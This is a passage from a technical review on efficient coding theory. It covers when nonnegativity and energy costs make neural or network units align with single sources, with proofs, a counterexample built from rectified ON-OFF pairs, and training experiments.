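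The reason is clearest if we penalize only the read-out weights. As in Theorem 2 with such a penalty, activity and weights contribute equally to the total cost when the code has its best scale, and the total is:

2√(L × activity cost × squared read-out weights)

L now multiplies the cost of every code by the same factor, √L, so it has no influence on which code is best. In this case, the off-diagonal entries of F are:

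Fⱼₗ = rⱼₗ√((σⱼ² + aⱼ²)(σₗ² + aₗ²)) − Cⱼₗ

where rⱼₗ is the cosine of the angle between columns j and l. For the four samples this is 2r, so the limit is 0.5 for every L. Penalizing the incoming weights as well makes the limit stricter, but their effect vanishes as L approaches zero, because the code becomes faint and its incoming weights become small.

With an overlap of 0.8, for example, the best code under a read-out penalty has three units. Two carry one source each, with a weight of 0.79, and the third carries both, with a weight of 0.48 on each. An aligned code with the same squared read-out weights uses 4% more energy. The third unit's offset takes a lot of energy, but the unit strengthens the code along s₁ + s₂, where the data vary much more than along s₁ − s₂, and this greatly reduces the read-out weight needed.

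Overlap can also turn a mixed code into an aligned one. With the three samples that remain after removing (−1, −1), orthogonal columns lead to a mixed code because a unit that carries s₁ + s₂ uses so little energy. If the columns point in roughly opposite directions, the data vary little along s₁ + s₂, so there is less reason to strengthen the code in that direction. Under a read-out penalty, the best code becomes aligned when r is below −0.5. In simulations, Dorrell and colleagues found that changing the overlap turned an aligned code into a mixed one in one data set and did the reverse in another.

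The condition is therefore exact, apart from its boundary, but it is hard to apply to a real brain or a large network because it requires knowing the sources, how they mix, and how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity. It is more useful for predicting how a known data set should shape a code than for discovering unknown sources.

### When no rotation stays nonnegative

We can instead start with a recorded population and ask whether its individual units matter. Suppose the dot products between its responses are optimal. Any other code with the same dot products is a rotation of this one, and is equally good if its activities are also nonnegative. If the only such rotations reorder the units, then every optimal code contains the same units, with the same tuning curves. Unlike in the previous problem, we cannot change the offsets separately, because this would change the dot products.

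Theorem 2 of *Convex Efficient Coding* gives a sufficient condition. Let μⱼ be the mean activity of unit j. Choose any positive definite matrix F with μⱼ² along its diagonal, and center its ellipse at the mean activity of the population. The ellipse extends a distance μⱼ below the mean of unit j, so it just touches zero activity for every unit. The rotation can only reorder the units if, for at least one choice of F:

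- the convex hull of the responses encloses the ellipse;
- the hull touches the ellipse only in the directions of single units, in the same sense as before.

The proof resembles the last step of the previous one. Let o be a row of the rotation matrix, so that o·z is the activity of one new unit. This activity is nonnegative in every sample, and therefore at every point in the convex hull, including the ellipse. The lowest value of o·z on the ellipse is o·μ − √(oᵀFo), so:

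(o·μ)² ≥ oᵀFo

The left sides of these inequalities, summed over all the rows, give |μ|², because a rotation preserves lengths. The right sides sum to the trace of F, which is also |μ|². Each inequality must therefore be an equality, and the second part of the condition allows this only if o has a single nonzero entry. Since the new activity is nonnegative, that entry is 1, and the new unit is one of the old ones.

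The theorem makes no assumptions about sources, and the responses do not have to be independent or linear in anything. Two units with the responses (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) satisfy the condition because a circle of radius 1 around (1, 1) fits inside the square these points form. Dorrell and colleagues also tried two units that each respond most strongly at one position along a line. The condition held when the preferred positions were far enough apart, but failed when the tuning curves overlapped more. In the second case, the researchers found a rotation that gave two different nonnegative tuning curves with the same dot products.

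The condition is not necessary, although they conjectured that it might be. A counterexample has the responses (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose mean is (1, 1). The first unit is silent only in the response (0, 1), so an ellipse inside the hull would have to touch zero activity at that point. This forces F to be the identity matrix, whose circle does not fit in the diamond formed by the four responses. Yet the only rotations that keep these responses nonnegative are reorderings of the units. The responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) rule out negative entries in the rotation matrix, and an orthogonal matrix without negative entries can only reorder the units, as in the proof of Plumbley's theorem.

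The condition becomes less strict if the ellipse only has to lie in the cone spanned by the responses, rather than in their convex hull. The proof still works because whether o·z is nonnegative does not depend on the length of z. In the example, the cone is the whole quadrant, which contains the circle.

Often only part of a population has fixed tuning. For instance, two units that represent a location on a floor might be free to rotate among themselves even if neither can mix with a unit that represents color. Dorrell and colleagues prove a version of the result for such groups, again allowing the offsets to change. They assume that the cost uniquely determines the dot products of the centered responses. Under this assumption, if two groups of units carry range-independent signals, no optimal code mixes the groups. If a code did mix them, splitting each mixed unit into one unit per group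 would preserve those dot products and reduce the sum of the squared offsets.

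## A counterexample: rectified codes can be rotated freely

The alignment theorems so far apply to populations whose activity is linear in the sources. In such a population, only an offset can keep a unit's activity nonnegative, and mixing sources makes the offset larger. Units that respond nonlinearly can stay nonnegative without an offset. A code made of such units can use less energy than any linear code, and a mixed one can use as little energy as an aligned one.

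### Activity that the read-out ignores

The published proof of Theorem 2 by Whittington and colleagues does not account for activity that has no effect on the read-out. Such activity can keep units nonnegative using less energy than an offset.

In the earlier example of a pair of units that represents one source s, the activities are f(s) + s and f(s) − s, where the read-out ignores the shared amount f(s). If s is spread evenly between −1 and 1, their activity cost is the mean of:

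(f + s)² + (f − s)² = 2f² + 2s²

The constant f = 1, an ordinary offset, has the lowest energy cost of any linear choice, at 2 + 2/3 = 8/3. Using f = |s| instead halves the cost to 4/3, the lowest possible while keeping both units nonnegative. The read-out is the same in both cases.

With f = |s|, the first unit has activity 2[s]₊ and the second has activity 2[−s]₊, where [x]₊ is the larger of x and 0. The first unit is active only when s is positive, and the second only when s is negative. Such units form a *rectified pair*, or ON-OFF pair, in which one unit carries the positive part of a signal and the other carries the negative part.

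The energy saving depends on the source's distribution. For a symmetric source with variance σ² and largest value a, the rectified pair uses 2σ²/(σ² + a²) times as much energy as the best linear code with the same squared read-out weights. The two codes use the same energy if the source takes only the values −a and a. If a is five standard deviations, the pair uses a thirteenth as much energy as the linear code, which needs an offset large enough for the rare extremes.

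Other measures of efficiency give a smaller advantage. *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result about Fisher information, which measures how precisely a neuron's spikes determine the value of a signal. For randomly timed (Poisson) spikes and a fixed total firing rate, splitting a signal into ON and OFF channels at most doubles the information per spike. The information doubles only for symmetric signals with mean zero. If the signal is never negative, the OFF channel is redundant and there is no gain.

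### Two sources and four units

The counterexample by Whittington and colleagues has two independent sources, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. It first rotates them by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Four units then carry [u]₊, [v]₊, [−u]₊ and [−v]₊. Each unit depends on both sources, so the code is mixed. Subtracting the third activity from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives v. The read-out then reverses the rotation to recover both sources exactly.

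For example, if s₁ is 0.6 and s₂ is 0.2, then u is 0.57 and v is 0.28, so only the first two units are active. If s₁ changes to −0.6, u becomes −0.28 and v becomes −0.57, so only the last two units are active.

The squares of each unit's read-out weights sum to 1, so the total for the four units is 4. (In the paper, the read-out produces four measurements instead of the two sources, but the mixing matrix has orthonormal columns, so the total is the same.) Only one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the squared activities add up to u² in one pair and v² in the other. The activity cost is therefore the mean of u² + v². This equals the mean of s₁² + s₂², which is 2/3.

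By Theorem 2, a linear code with the same total squared read-out weight has an activity cost of at least 4/3. This bound holds for any number of units, so two extra units would not bring a linear code below it. If a penalty on read-out weights replaces the fixed total, both codes can adjust their scale, and the rectified code's total cost is 29% lower.

The same calculation works at every angle because u² + v² always equals s₁² + s₂². The table below compares the rectified code with a linear code that carries the same two signals. Both have squared read-out weights of 4.

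| Angle | Activity cost, linear code | Activity cost, rectified code |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 5° | 1.51 | 0.67 |
| 15° | 1.83 | 0.67 |
| 45° | 2.33 | 0.67 |

At 0 degrees, two of the rectified units carry s₁ and the other two carry s₂, so the code is aligned. It uses the same amount of energy as the codes at other angles.

A nonnegative linear code's cost depends on how far its signals extend below zero, which changes as the code is rotated. For any sources with mean zero, including correlated ones, the cost of these rectified codes depends only on the sum of the signals' mean squares, which rotation does not change. If rectified pairs carry the signals Ms, replacing M with OM, where O is a rotation, leaves both the activity cost and the squared read-out weights unchanged, as it did for linear codes that were allowed to be negative.

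### Why no code uses less energy

Whittington and colleagues prove that 2/3 is the minimum energy for any nonnegative code, linear or not, that has a linear read-out with squared weights of 4. No aligned code with such a read-out can therefore use less energy than the rectified code.

The proof compares the responses to opposite objects, s and −s, which are equally likely. Let δ = z(s) − z(−s) be the difference between these responses. The read-out must turn z(s) into Ds and z(−s) into −Ds, so Wδ = 2Ds. Multiplying by Dᵀ gives:

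Aδ = 2s, where A = DᵀW

Because the read-out weights are limited, the mean squared difference between the two responses has a minimum. The shortest δ that satisfies the equation above has squared length 4sᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹s. Each source has a variance of 1/3, so the mean of |δ|² is at least 4/3 times the trace of (AAᵀ)⁻¹. If AAᵀ has eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, this trace is 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂. The sum λ₁ + λ₂ equals the total of the squared read-out weights, which is at most 4, so the trace is at least 1. The mean of |δ|² is therefore at least 4/3.

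Nonnegativity then gives a lower bound on the energy. Expanding the square gives:

|δ|² = |z(s)|² + |z(−s)|² − 2z(s)·z(−s)

The dot product of two nonnegative responses cannot be negative, so |δ|² is at most |z(s)|² + |z(−s)|². This sum averages twice the activity cost, so the activity cost is at least half of 4/3, or 2/3.

A code reaches this bound only if z(s)·z(−s) is zero, which means that no unit is active for both an object and its opposite. Rectified pairs satisfy this condition at every angle. A linear unit with an offset usually violates it, because the offset keeps the unit active on both sides of the mean.

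By the same proof, every rotation of the rectified code is optimal for any number of uncorrelated sources with equal variance, provided that s and −s are equally likely. The sources do not have to be independent or range-independent.

### A different kind of rotation

In the first section, rotational freedom meant rotating the activities themselves. Here the rotation comes before the rectification, and this order affects the similarity of responses.

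The objects (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate different units in the aligned rectified code, so the dot product of their responses is 0. In the 45-degree code, both activate the unit that carries [u]₊, and the dot product is 0.5. The two codes therefore differ in representational similarity, although they have the same cost and output.

If we instead rotate the four activities of either code directly, some activity becomes negative unless the rotation only reorders the units. Each unit is the only active one for some objects, so a negative entry in the rotation matrix would produce a negative activity. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues make the same observation about a single ON-OFF pair. Their argument that optimal codes have unique tuning curves also requires the cost to determine a single best matrix of dot products. The cost does this with one source, but in the counterexample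 there are infinitely many best matrices, one for each angle between 0 and 90 degrees and all their averages.

An average of two such matrices corresponds to a population that contains both codes, with every activity divided by √2. An optimal population can therefore have some units that follow a single source and others that follow mixtures. The difference between the two kinds of unit does not affect energy use or the output.

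### When to split one variable

Only some variables benefit from a rectified pair. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin conjectured that this depends on how sparse the variable is, and Dorrell and colleagues derived the threshold in the same paper. They consider a variable I whose lowest value is 0, and minimise the activity cost plus a penalty on squared read-out weights. The activities may be any nonnegative functions of I, as long as a linear read-out recovers I exactly.

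They show that the best population contains at most two kinds of response. ON units have activity proportional to [I − b]₊ and OFF units to [b − I]₊, where b is a dividing point. If b is 0, the OFF units are silent and the ON units carry the whole variable. Once the scale of each unit is optimal, the total cost is proportional to:

√(mean of [I − b]₊²) + √(mean of [b − I]₊²)

Suppose we raise b slightly above 0. The ON units become less active whenever I is positive, which reduces the first term by b × mean(I)/√mean(I²). The OFF units now respond when I is 0, which adds b√P(I = 0). The increase outweighs the reduction, and a single channel is best, when:

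P(I = 0) > mean(I)²/mean(I²)

The problem is convex, so this test of small changes also determines the best code overall. If the lowest value of I is not 0, one can subtract it first. One must also choose the sign of I that makes a single channel use less energy.

Suppose I is 0 with probability p and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its mean is (1 − p)/2 and its mean square is (1 − p)/3, so the right-hand side is 3(1 − p)/4. A single channel is best when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

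| Probability that I = 0 | Best dividing point b | Total cost saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 3/7 or more | 0 | none |

The OFF units fade out gradually as the variable becomes sparser. Near the threshold, the saving is so small that other costs could easily determine whether the OFF units remain.

The exact threshold depends on the activity measure. Dorrell studied the same question for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe another network's activity as a sum of a few features. They usually penalize the sum of activities, not the sum of their squares. When the penalty is weak, the best dividing point is the median of the variable, because the median minimizes the mean of |I − b|. The median is 0 if I is 0 more than half the time, so the threshold is ½ for every distribution. A variable from the example above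 with p = 0.45 would get one channel if the penalty were on squared activities, but two if it were on their sum.

Trained sparse autoencoders do contain such pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that in autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the most frequently active units tend to form pairs with nearly opposite read-out directions. Dorrell notes that these pairs disappear when the activation function allows negative values. This is good evidence that nonnegativity causes the splitting, but it does not show whether the direction a pair represents is a single meaningful variable.

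### Several sparse sources

The sparsity threshold is a result about one variable. With several, one also has to choose which signals to split, and the threshold does not determine whether they should be single sources or mixtures.

An example suggests that aligned codes again have an advantage when sources are sparse and nonnegative. Suppose two independent sources are each 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An aligned code needs only two ON units. After a 45-degree rotation, s₁ + s₂ is still never negative and needs one unit, but s₁ − s₂ takes both signs and needs a rectified pair. With a penalty on read-out weights and the best scale for each unit, the rotated code's total cost is 20% higher. Rotation now increases the cost because it requires an OFF unit that the aligned code doesn't need. This doesn't prove that the best code is aligned, since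 other nonlinear codes might have a lower cost than both.

The alignment theorem by Zhou and Klindt covers only codes with as many units as sources, so it doesn't cover codes with an extra OFF unit. When there are more units than sources, they show only that the part of the activity that affects the read-out is linear. The rest may be nonlinear or arbitrary. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to sources that take both positive and negative values, and alignment was much worse in their simulations with such sources.

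### What this means for ReLU layers

An ordinary hidden layer of rectified linear units, a type common in machine learning, can compute the code in this counterexample. Its incoming weights produce u, v, −u and −v, and the activation function replaces the negative values with zero. No unit needs an offset.

This conflicts with a passage that Whittington and colleagues kept in the corrected paper. They explain the alignment of the last hidden layer in their deep ReLU networks by noting that its read-out is linear, "so our theory directly applies". But the corrected Theorem 2 also requires the activities to be linear. They are more accurate in the correction at the start of their appendix, where they write that the theorems do not cover nonlinear codes. They still maintain that nonnegativity and energy efficiency lead to alignment in nonlinear networks, but as an experimental finding.

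They also conjecture that these constraints push every layer to be as linear in the sources, and as aligned, as possible. This cannot be true in general, because the lowest-energy codes in the counterexample are nonlinear and most of them are mixed.

The later alignment theorems by Dorrell and colleagues also assume linear codes, and their evidence for nonlinear networks is likewise empirical.

Even so, ReLU networks often did align in practice. One possible reason is that training usually penalizes incoming weights as well, while the counterexample penalizes only activity and read-out weights. A rectified pair needs two sets of incoming weights where a single unit needs one. Suppose the total penalty is the activity penalty plus L times the squared weights in both layers, and the network receives the two evenly spread sources directly. The rectified code then has a lower total penalty than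 the aligned linear code only if L is below 2/9. Above that value, the aligned linear code has the lower penalty, and a ReLU layer can compute it with offsets large enough that its units never switch off.

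## What happens when the other assumptions are relaxed

Besides a linear code and nonnegative activity, the alignment theorems assume a penalty on squared activity, exact recovery of the sources, sources that are each a single number, and a read-out that only has to recover the sources themselves. Alignment still holds under some changes to these additional assumptions, but not all.

### Other ways to charge for activity

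Real neurons' energy use is not known to grow with the square of their activity. In *Range, not Independence*, Dorrell and colleagues replace the mean square of each unit's activity with its mean p-th power. They show that range-independent sources (whose extremes occur in every combination) still get separate units for any p above 1.

The proof again splits a mixed unit into one unit per source, whose activities never add up to more than the mixed unit's. Nonnegative numbers x and y satisfy

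(x + y)ᵖ ≥ xᵖ + yᵖ

whenever p is at least 1, and if p is above 1 the two sides are equal only when x or y is zero. Splitting the unit therefore reduces the activity cost, and it doesn't increase the weight cost.

At p = 1 the two sides are always equal. A unit with activity 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 1.4 has a mean of 1.4, and the two units that could replace it have means of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to the same total. Dorrell and colleagues warn that some mixed codes might then be as good as aligned ones. The tie limits this argument, but it does not prove that the best mixed code ties with the best aligned one, because splitting can leave several weak units for the same source, and merging them saves energy. If two units carry one source with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a single unit with a weight of 1 has the same sum of squared weights but a mean activity of 1 instead of 1.4.

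This is enough to settle the case of a linear code that receives range-independent sources directly and must recover them exactly. When the sources have mean zero, the total mean activity is the sum of the offsets, which is at least:

Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ |Mⱼᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the distance from the mean of source i to its nearer extreme. Among columns of M with the same Euclidean length, the sum of absolute values is smallest for a column with a single nonzero entry. A code with exactly one unit per source achieves this minimum for every column and also minimises the squared read-out weights. No other code does both, so units still align with single sources at p = 1. However, duplicating a unit now raises the energy cost, because four copies with half the activity each have twice the total activity of the original.

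*Convex Efficient Coding* uses a different variant of the energy cost, which sums each unit's activity over all samples and then squares the total. If the code is linear and the sources have mean zero, each unit's mean activity equals its offset, so this cost is proportional to the sum of the squared offsets. The covariances then disappear from the condition for alignment, which becomes b(w)² > Σⱼ wⱼ²aⱼ². Correlations between the sources matter only if they remove some of the extreme combinations. For general powers p, nobody has derived a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

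### Sparsity without nonnegativity

Whittington and Dorrell note that penalties other than the squared one can break rotational symmetry even without nonnegativity, but these penalties may still favor mixed codes. Sparse coding, for example, usually penalizes the sum of absolute activities, which pushes many activities toward zero.

Take two independent sources spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let activity be negative. Each source has a mean absolute value of ½, so the aligned code has a total of 1. After a rotation by an angle t of up to 45 degrees, the total is:

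(2 cos t + 1/cos t)/3

This falls steadily as t grows. The table compares it with the total when activity must be nonnegative and each unit has the smallest possible offset.

| Angle t | Total mean absolute activity, negative values allowed | Total mean activity, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 15° | 0.99 | 2.45 |
| 30° | 0.96 | 2.73 |
| 45° | 0.94 | 2.83 |

The same penalty thus favors the most mixed code in one column and the aligned code in the other. Whittington and colleagues explain the first column geometrically. Patterns of activity with the same sum of absolute values form a diamond, and a square cloud of points fits best inside a diamond when the square stands on one corner. They also trained linear networks on six evenly spread sources with sparsity penalties of various strengths, and none produced aligned codes. They conclude that rectified linear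 units lead to alignment because the units enforce nonnegativity, not because they make activity sparse.

That conclusion holds for evenly spread sources, but the heading of their appendix, "Sparsity does not promote disentanglement", is too general. For independent Gaussian sources with equal variance, the total is the same at every angle. For sources with heavier tails, which are usually near zero but occasionally large, the order reverses and the aligned code has the lower total. If both sources follow a Laplace distribution, the 45-degree code has a total 6% higher than the aligned one. If each source is zero 90% of the time and otherwise evenly spread between −1 and 1, the total is 37% higher. Sparse coding can therefore favor aligned codes for such sources even without nonnegativity.

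### Imperfect reconstruction

Neither brains nor trained networks reproduce their inputs perfectly. When errors are allowed, rare events matter less than the exact theorems imply.

Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with four samples at the corners of a square. One corner has a probability of 0.01 and the others have 0.33 each. The sources are range-independent, so a code that must be exact is aligned. When they penalized errors heavily, the optimized code was aligned. When they reduced the penalty, the code lost accuracy at the rare corner and became mixed.

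When the corner (−1, −1) never occurred, a mixed code with the activities 0.89(1 − s₁), 0.89(1 − s₂) and 0.54(s₁ + s₂) used 7% less energy than the aligned code. If that corner occurs rarely, the third unit would need an activity of −1.08 there, but a rectified unit stays silent, so the read-out gives −0.58 for each source instead of −1. Because the corner is rare, this adds only 0.0036 to the mean squared error, while the energy is 2.54, compared with 2.72 for the aligned code. The mixed code is therefore better unless squared error is weighted more than about 50 times as heavily as squared activity.

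If the units are rectified, some mixing can still be optimal even with a heavier penalty on errors. Suppose we add a unit with a small weight ε on both sources and weaken the other units to compensate. This reduces activity by 1.4ε² but adds only about 0.08ε⁴ to the squared error. A small amount of mixing is therefore always better than none in this example, although the best amount shrinks toward zero as the penalty on errors grows.

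In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues derive an exact condition for linear codes that must stay nonnegative in every sample, including the rare ones, but may reconstruct the data imperfectly. The total cost is the mean squared error plus α times the activity cost and β times the squared weights. The condition is still that the convex hull of the samples encloses an ellipse, which now comes from the matrix:

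F = (β/α)(K⁻¹GK⁻¹ − G⁻¹) − C, where K = βC⁻¹ + diag(gⱼ²)

As before, C is the covariance of the sources, G contains the dot products of the mixing columns, and gⱼ is the weight of source j in the best aligned code, which one now has to find numerically. If both penalties approach zero in a fixed ratio, K becomes diag(gⱼ²) and the condition reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise, both the size and the ratio of the penalties matter. In one simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, the same data produced an aligned code under weak penalties and a mixed one under strong penalties.

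Range independence no longer guarantees alignment in this setting. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 45% of the samples and the other two corners 5% each. If the mixing columns are orthogonal with length 1 and α = β, the best code is aligned only while the penalties are below 0.10. Above that, a unit that carries s₁ + s₂ reduces the total cost. The variance along s₁ + s₂ is nine times that along s₁ − s₂, and when the penalties are high, reproducing the direction with more variance reduces the total cost most.

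Penalties can also be heavy enough to remove a source altogether. With α = β, an independent source spread evenly between −1 and 1 disappears from the code once the penalties reach 0.22, because representing it would add more in penalties than it would save in error.

### Categories

An animal in a picture may be a cat, a dog or a horse, but not two of these at once. We can describe its category with n *one-hot* variables, where the variable for the current category is 1 and the others are 0. These variables are not range-independent, because no two are ever 1 together. Whittington and colleagues prove that an optimal code still represents each category with separate units, although this sort of dependence can make mixing worthwhile in the linear theory.

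In their theorem, the n categories are equally likely, and the population responds to category i with a fixed list of nonnegative activities, mᵢ. The read-out has no constant term and must turn mᵢ into a target vector for category i. The targets are perpendicular to each other and all have length d, and the squared read-out weights sum to K. Any set of responses to n categories is a linear function of the one-hot variables, so the theorem doesn't need to assume a linear code.

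The proof has three steps:

1. The activity cost is the average of |mᵢ|², so it depends only on the lengths of the responses.
2. For given lengths, the read-out weights are smallest when the responses are perpendicular. Otherwise the read-out needs extra weights to tell them apart. The squared weights are therefore at least d² Σᵢ 1/|mᵢ|², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the activity cost is at least nd²/K. Only perpendicular responses of equal length reach this bound.
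3. As in the proof of Plumbley's theorem, two nonnegative responses can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Each unit therefore responds to at most one category.

With two categories, two units and d = 1, the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be read out with squared weights that sum to 2. The responses (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) have the same activity cost because their lengths are the same, but they overlap, so the squared read-out weights sum to about 5.6.

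Units therefore align for a different reason than in the linear theory. There are no offsets, because a unit can be silent for every category it doesn't represent. A unit that responds to both cats and dogs uses exactly as much energy as two units that respond to one each. Mixing is worse only because it makes the categories harder to read out.

The result still holds when some categories are more common than others. Unequal probabilities change how much the length of each response counts, but perpendicular responses still reduce the read-out weights without using more energy. The result also holds if the read-out can add a constant. Then only the differences between the responses matter, and nonnegative responses of given lengths are most spread out around their average when they are perpendicular. The minimum activity cost falls to (n − 1)d²/K, and again only units that respond to a single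 category reach it.

Sparsity alone can also separate categories. A response of length 1 has a total absolute activity of 1 if one unit carries it and 1.41 if two units share it equally. In simulations with six categories, Whittington and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty separated them, as did nonnegativity combined with energy costs.

### Sources with several dimensions and populations with too few units

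Range independence also keeps a source with several dimensions, such as a location on a floor, separate from other sources. To show this, Dorrell and colleagues write a unit's activity as u·x + v·y plus an offset, where x and y are lists of coordinates for two range-independent sources. The sums u·x and v·y are range-independent single numbers, so splitting them between two units saves energy for any power p above 1. The read-out weights are also smallest when the two sources occupy perpendicular sets of directions in the space of activities.

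This argument doesn't settle how units divide up the coordinates of one source. In a square room that an animal visits evenly, the distances along the two walls are range-independent, and a linear code would give them separate units. In a round room, every pair of perpendicular directions has the same variance and range, so every rotation of the two coordinates uses the same energy. Dorrell and colleagues have no necessary condition for sources with several dimensions. To derive one, they would need to know the best aligned code, and they suspect that finding it may be as hard as solving the whole problem.

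A linear code with fewer units than sources cannot recover all the sources, so the theorems for exact recovery do not apply. If the sources are independent with equal variance and range, and the data are a rotated copy of them, the reconstruction error and the weights do not favor any set of directions. The offsets therefore determine the best linear code, which is aligned with the sources but drops some of them. If the sources are correlated, a mixture may capture more of the variance than any single source, and no general result covers this case. The convexity argument in *Convex Efficient Coding* doesn't help, because it requires many units.

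### Tasks that require combinations of sources

The read-outs so far recover individual sources, but many tasks depend on how sources combine. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are each 1 or −1, and an animal should press a lever only when they are equal. The animal needs the product s₁s₂, which no weighted sum of s₁ and s₂ can provide. A unit that carries 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ does not help, since the read-out could already compute that sum.

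A unit with the rectified activity [s₁ + s₂]₊ does help, because:

s₁s₂ = 2[s₁ + s₂]₊ − s₁ − s₂ − 1

This is an example of *nonlinear mixed selectivity*. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines this as a code in which the response to a combination of features is not the sum of the responses to each feature.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues made the best-known case for units with mixed selectivity in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task. Their argument is about dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to describe all of a population's responses. According to the review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, nonlinear mixing raises dimensionality above what pure or linearly mixed units can reach, and the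 number of classifications a linear read-out can make grows exponentially with dimensionality.

For two binary sources, there are 16 ways to sort the four combinations into two groups. A threshold on a weighted sum of the sources can produce 14 of them. With three binary sources, it can produce only 104 of the 256 groupings. If the responses to all the combinations are linearly independent, a linear read-out can produce every grouping, so the animal can learn a new rule by changing only the read-out.

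Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) show in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that nonlinear mixing can help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably, which is another reason for mixing. The alignment theorems assume units without noise, and no one has proved whether their conclusions hold when activity is noisy.

The need for nonlinear combinations is consistent with the energy theory, because it changes what the read-out has to recover. Suppose the read-out must recover s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂, and all four combinations of s₁ and s₂ values are equally likely. We can treat these four combinations as categories. The variables s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂ and a constant of 1 form perpendicular targets of length 2, so the result for categories with a constant in the read-out applies.

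| Variables to recover | Activity cost, one unit per variable | Activity cost, one unit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 8/K | 8/K |
| s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂ | 18/K | 12/K |

In the first row, both codes are optimal, even among nonlinear codes. Once the task also requires the product, the best code has a separate unit for each combination, and codes with any other kind of unit do not reach the minimum. Each unit is mixed with respect to s₁ and s₂, so the same energy cost that can separate sources in a linear code leads to nonlinear mixing here.

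A code with separate units for each combination of sources becomes impractical as the number of sources grows, since ten binary sources have 1,024 combinations. It also generalizes poorly, because the weights for one combination provide no information about the weights for another. Whittington and colleagues suggest that these limits explain when each kind of code appears. An animal that has practiced a few types of trial many times can solve the task by recognizing which type it faces. An animal that must handle new combinations of familiar variables may do better with separate units for each variable.

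Dorrell and colleagues accept that nonlinear read-outs probably explain much of the mixed selectivity in some brain areas, such as the cerebellum. But they argue that mixed units alone are not evidence for it. Sources that are not range-independent can make mixing efficient even when the task is linear. A unit can also look mixed because the experimenter has left out a variable. For example, a neuron may follow only one object's position, which is correlated with the positions of two other objects. If the experimenter analyzes only those two, the neuron will appear to respond to both.

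Correlations can mislead even when the experimenter has measured all the relevant variables. *INTENSE* (2026), which presents a method for analysing calcium-imaging recordings, attributes about 40% of the apparent mixed selectivity in its hippocampal data to correlations among behavioral variables. The rest is consistent with genuine mixed coding.

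## Experiments on trained networks

The theorems identify the code with the lowest cost, but training may not find it, and most networks break at least one of the theorems' assumptions. Researchers have therefore trained networks on data with known sources and measured what the units follow. Most of the evidence comes from the 2023 experiments by Whittington and colleagues and later ones in *Range, not Independence*. Both papers report almost all their scores only in plots, so readers can tell which networks aligned but not exactly how well.

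### Removing one constraint at a time

Whittington and colleagues first trained a network with one linear hidden layer of 188 units. Its input was a random rotation of six independent sources, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. It had to produce six outputs, each a different random weighted sum of the sources. They used 200,000 samples and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The training loss added three penalties to the squared prediction error:

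- 0.001 times the squared activity;
- 0.0001 times the squared weights;
- 2 times the size of any negative activity.

The score, the *mutual information ratio*, is the largest share of a unit's information that concerns a single source, averaged over active units and rescaled to run from 0 (no preference) to 1 (one source only). It can look low even when alignment is good. With six sources, a unit with 80% of its information about one source scores only 0.76.

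With all three penalties, the network developed a separate group of units for each source. Removing any one penalty left the units mixed. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many connections to zero, did not align the units either.

The theory predicts two of these failures, because neither nonnegativity nor an activity cost is enough on its own. Removing the weight penalty is a less clear test, because without it no code has the lowest cost and the result depends on where training stops.

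The penalty on negative activity is soft, so units can occasionally fall below zero. A small increase in a unit's offset raises the activity penalty in proportion to the unit's mean activity, and lowers the penalty on negative activity in proportion to how often the unit is negative. With the penalties above, the two effects balance when a unit with a mean activity of 1 is negative in 0.1% of samples. So, unlike in the theorems, the offset doesn't have to be large enough to keep the unit from going negative for the rarest combinations of sources.

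The network above does not quite satisfy the corrected assumptions of the theorems by Whittington and colleagues, although they describe these assumptions as "exactly the linear-network settings of our simulations". Theorem 2 requires the sources to affect the output in orthogonal directions, but six random directions in a six-dimensional space are usually not orthogonal. Under the exact condition from *Convex Efficient Coding*, adapted to this network and its penalties, the best code is aligned only if the cosine between every two directions is between −0.58 and 0.58. About one random pair in six falls outside this range, and there are 15 pairs, so the best linear code should include some mixed units in most runs. These units may be hard to detect, because a few weakly mixed units among many aligned ones would barely change an average score.

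### Deeper networks and autoencoders

The same team then trained networks with five hidden layers of rectified linear units. On the same data, units in all five layers aligned with single variables. When the researchers cubed each input, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones aligned.

In the cubed version, units in the first layer could not have followed single sources, whatever the penalties. Each input was the cube of a mixture of all six sources, and with a typical random rotation, no weighted sum of these cubes depends on only one source. Units can follow single sources only after earlier layers have undone the cubing. The mixed early layers therefore show that the energy theory cannot apply equally to every layer, but they are not evidence against it.

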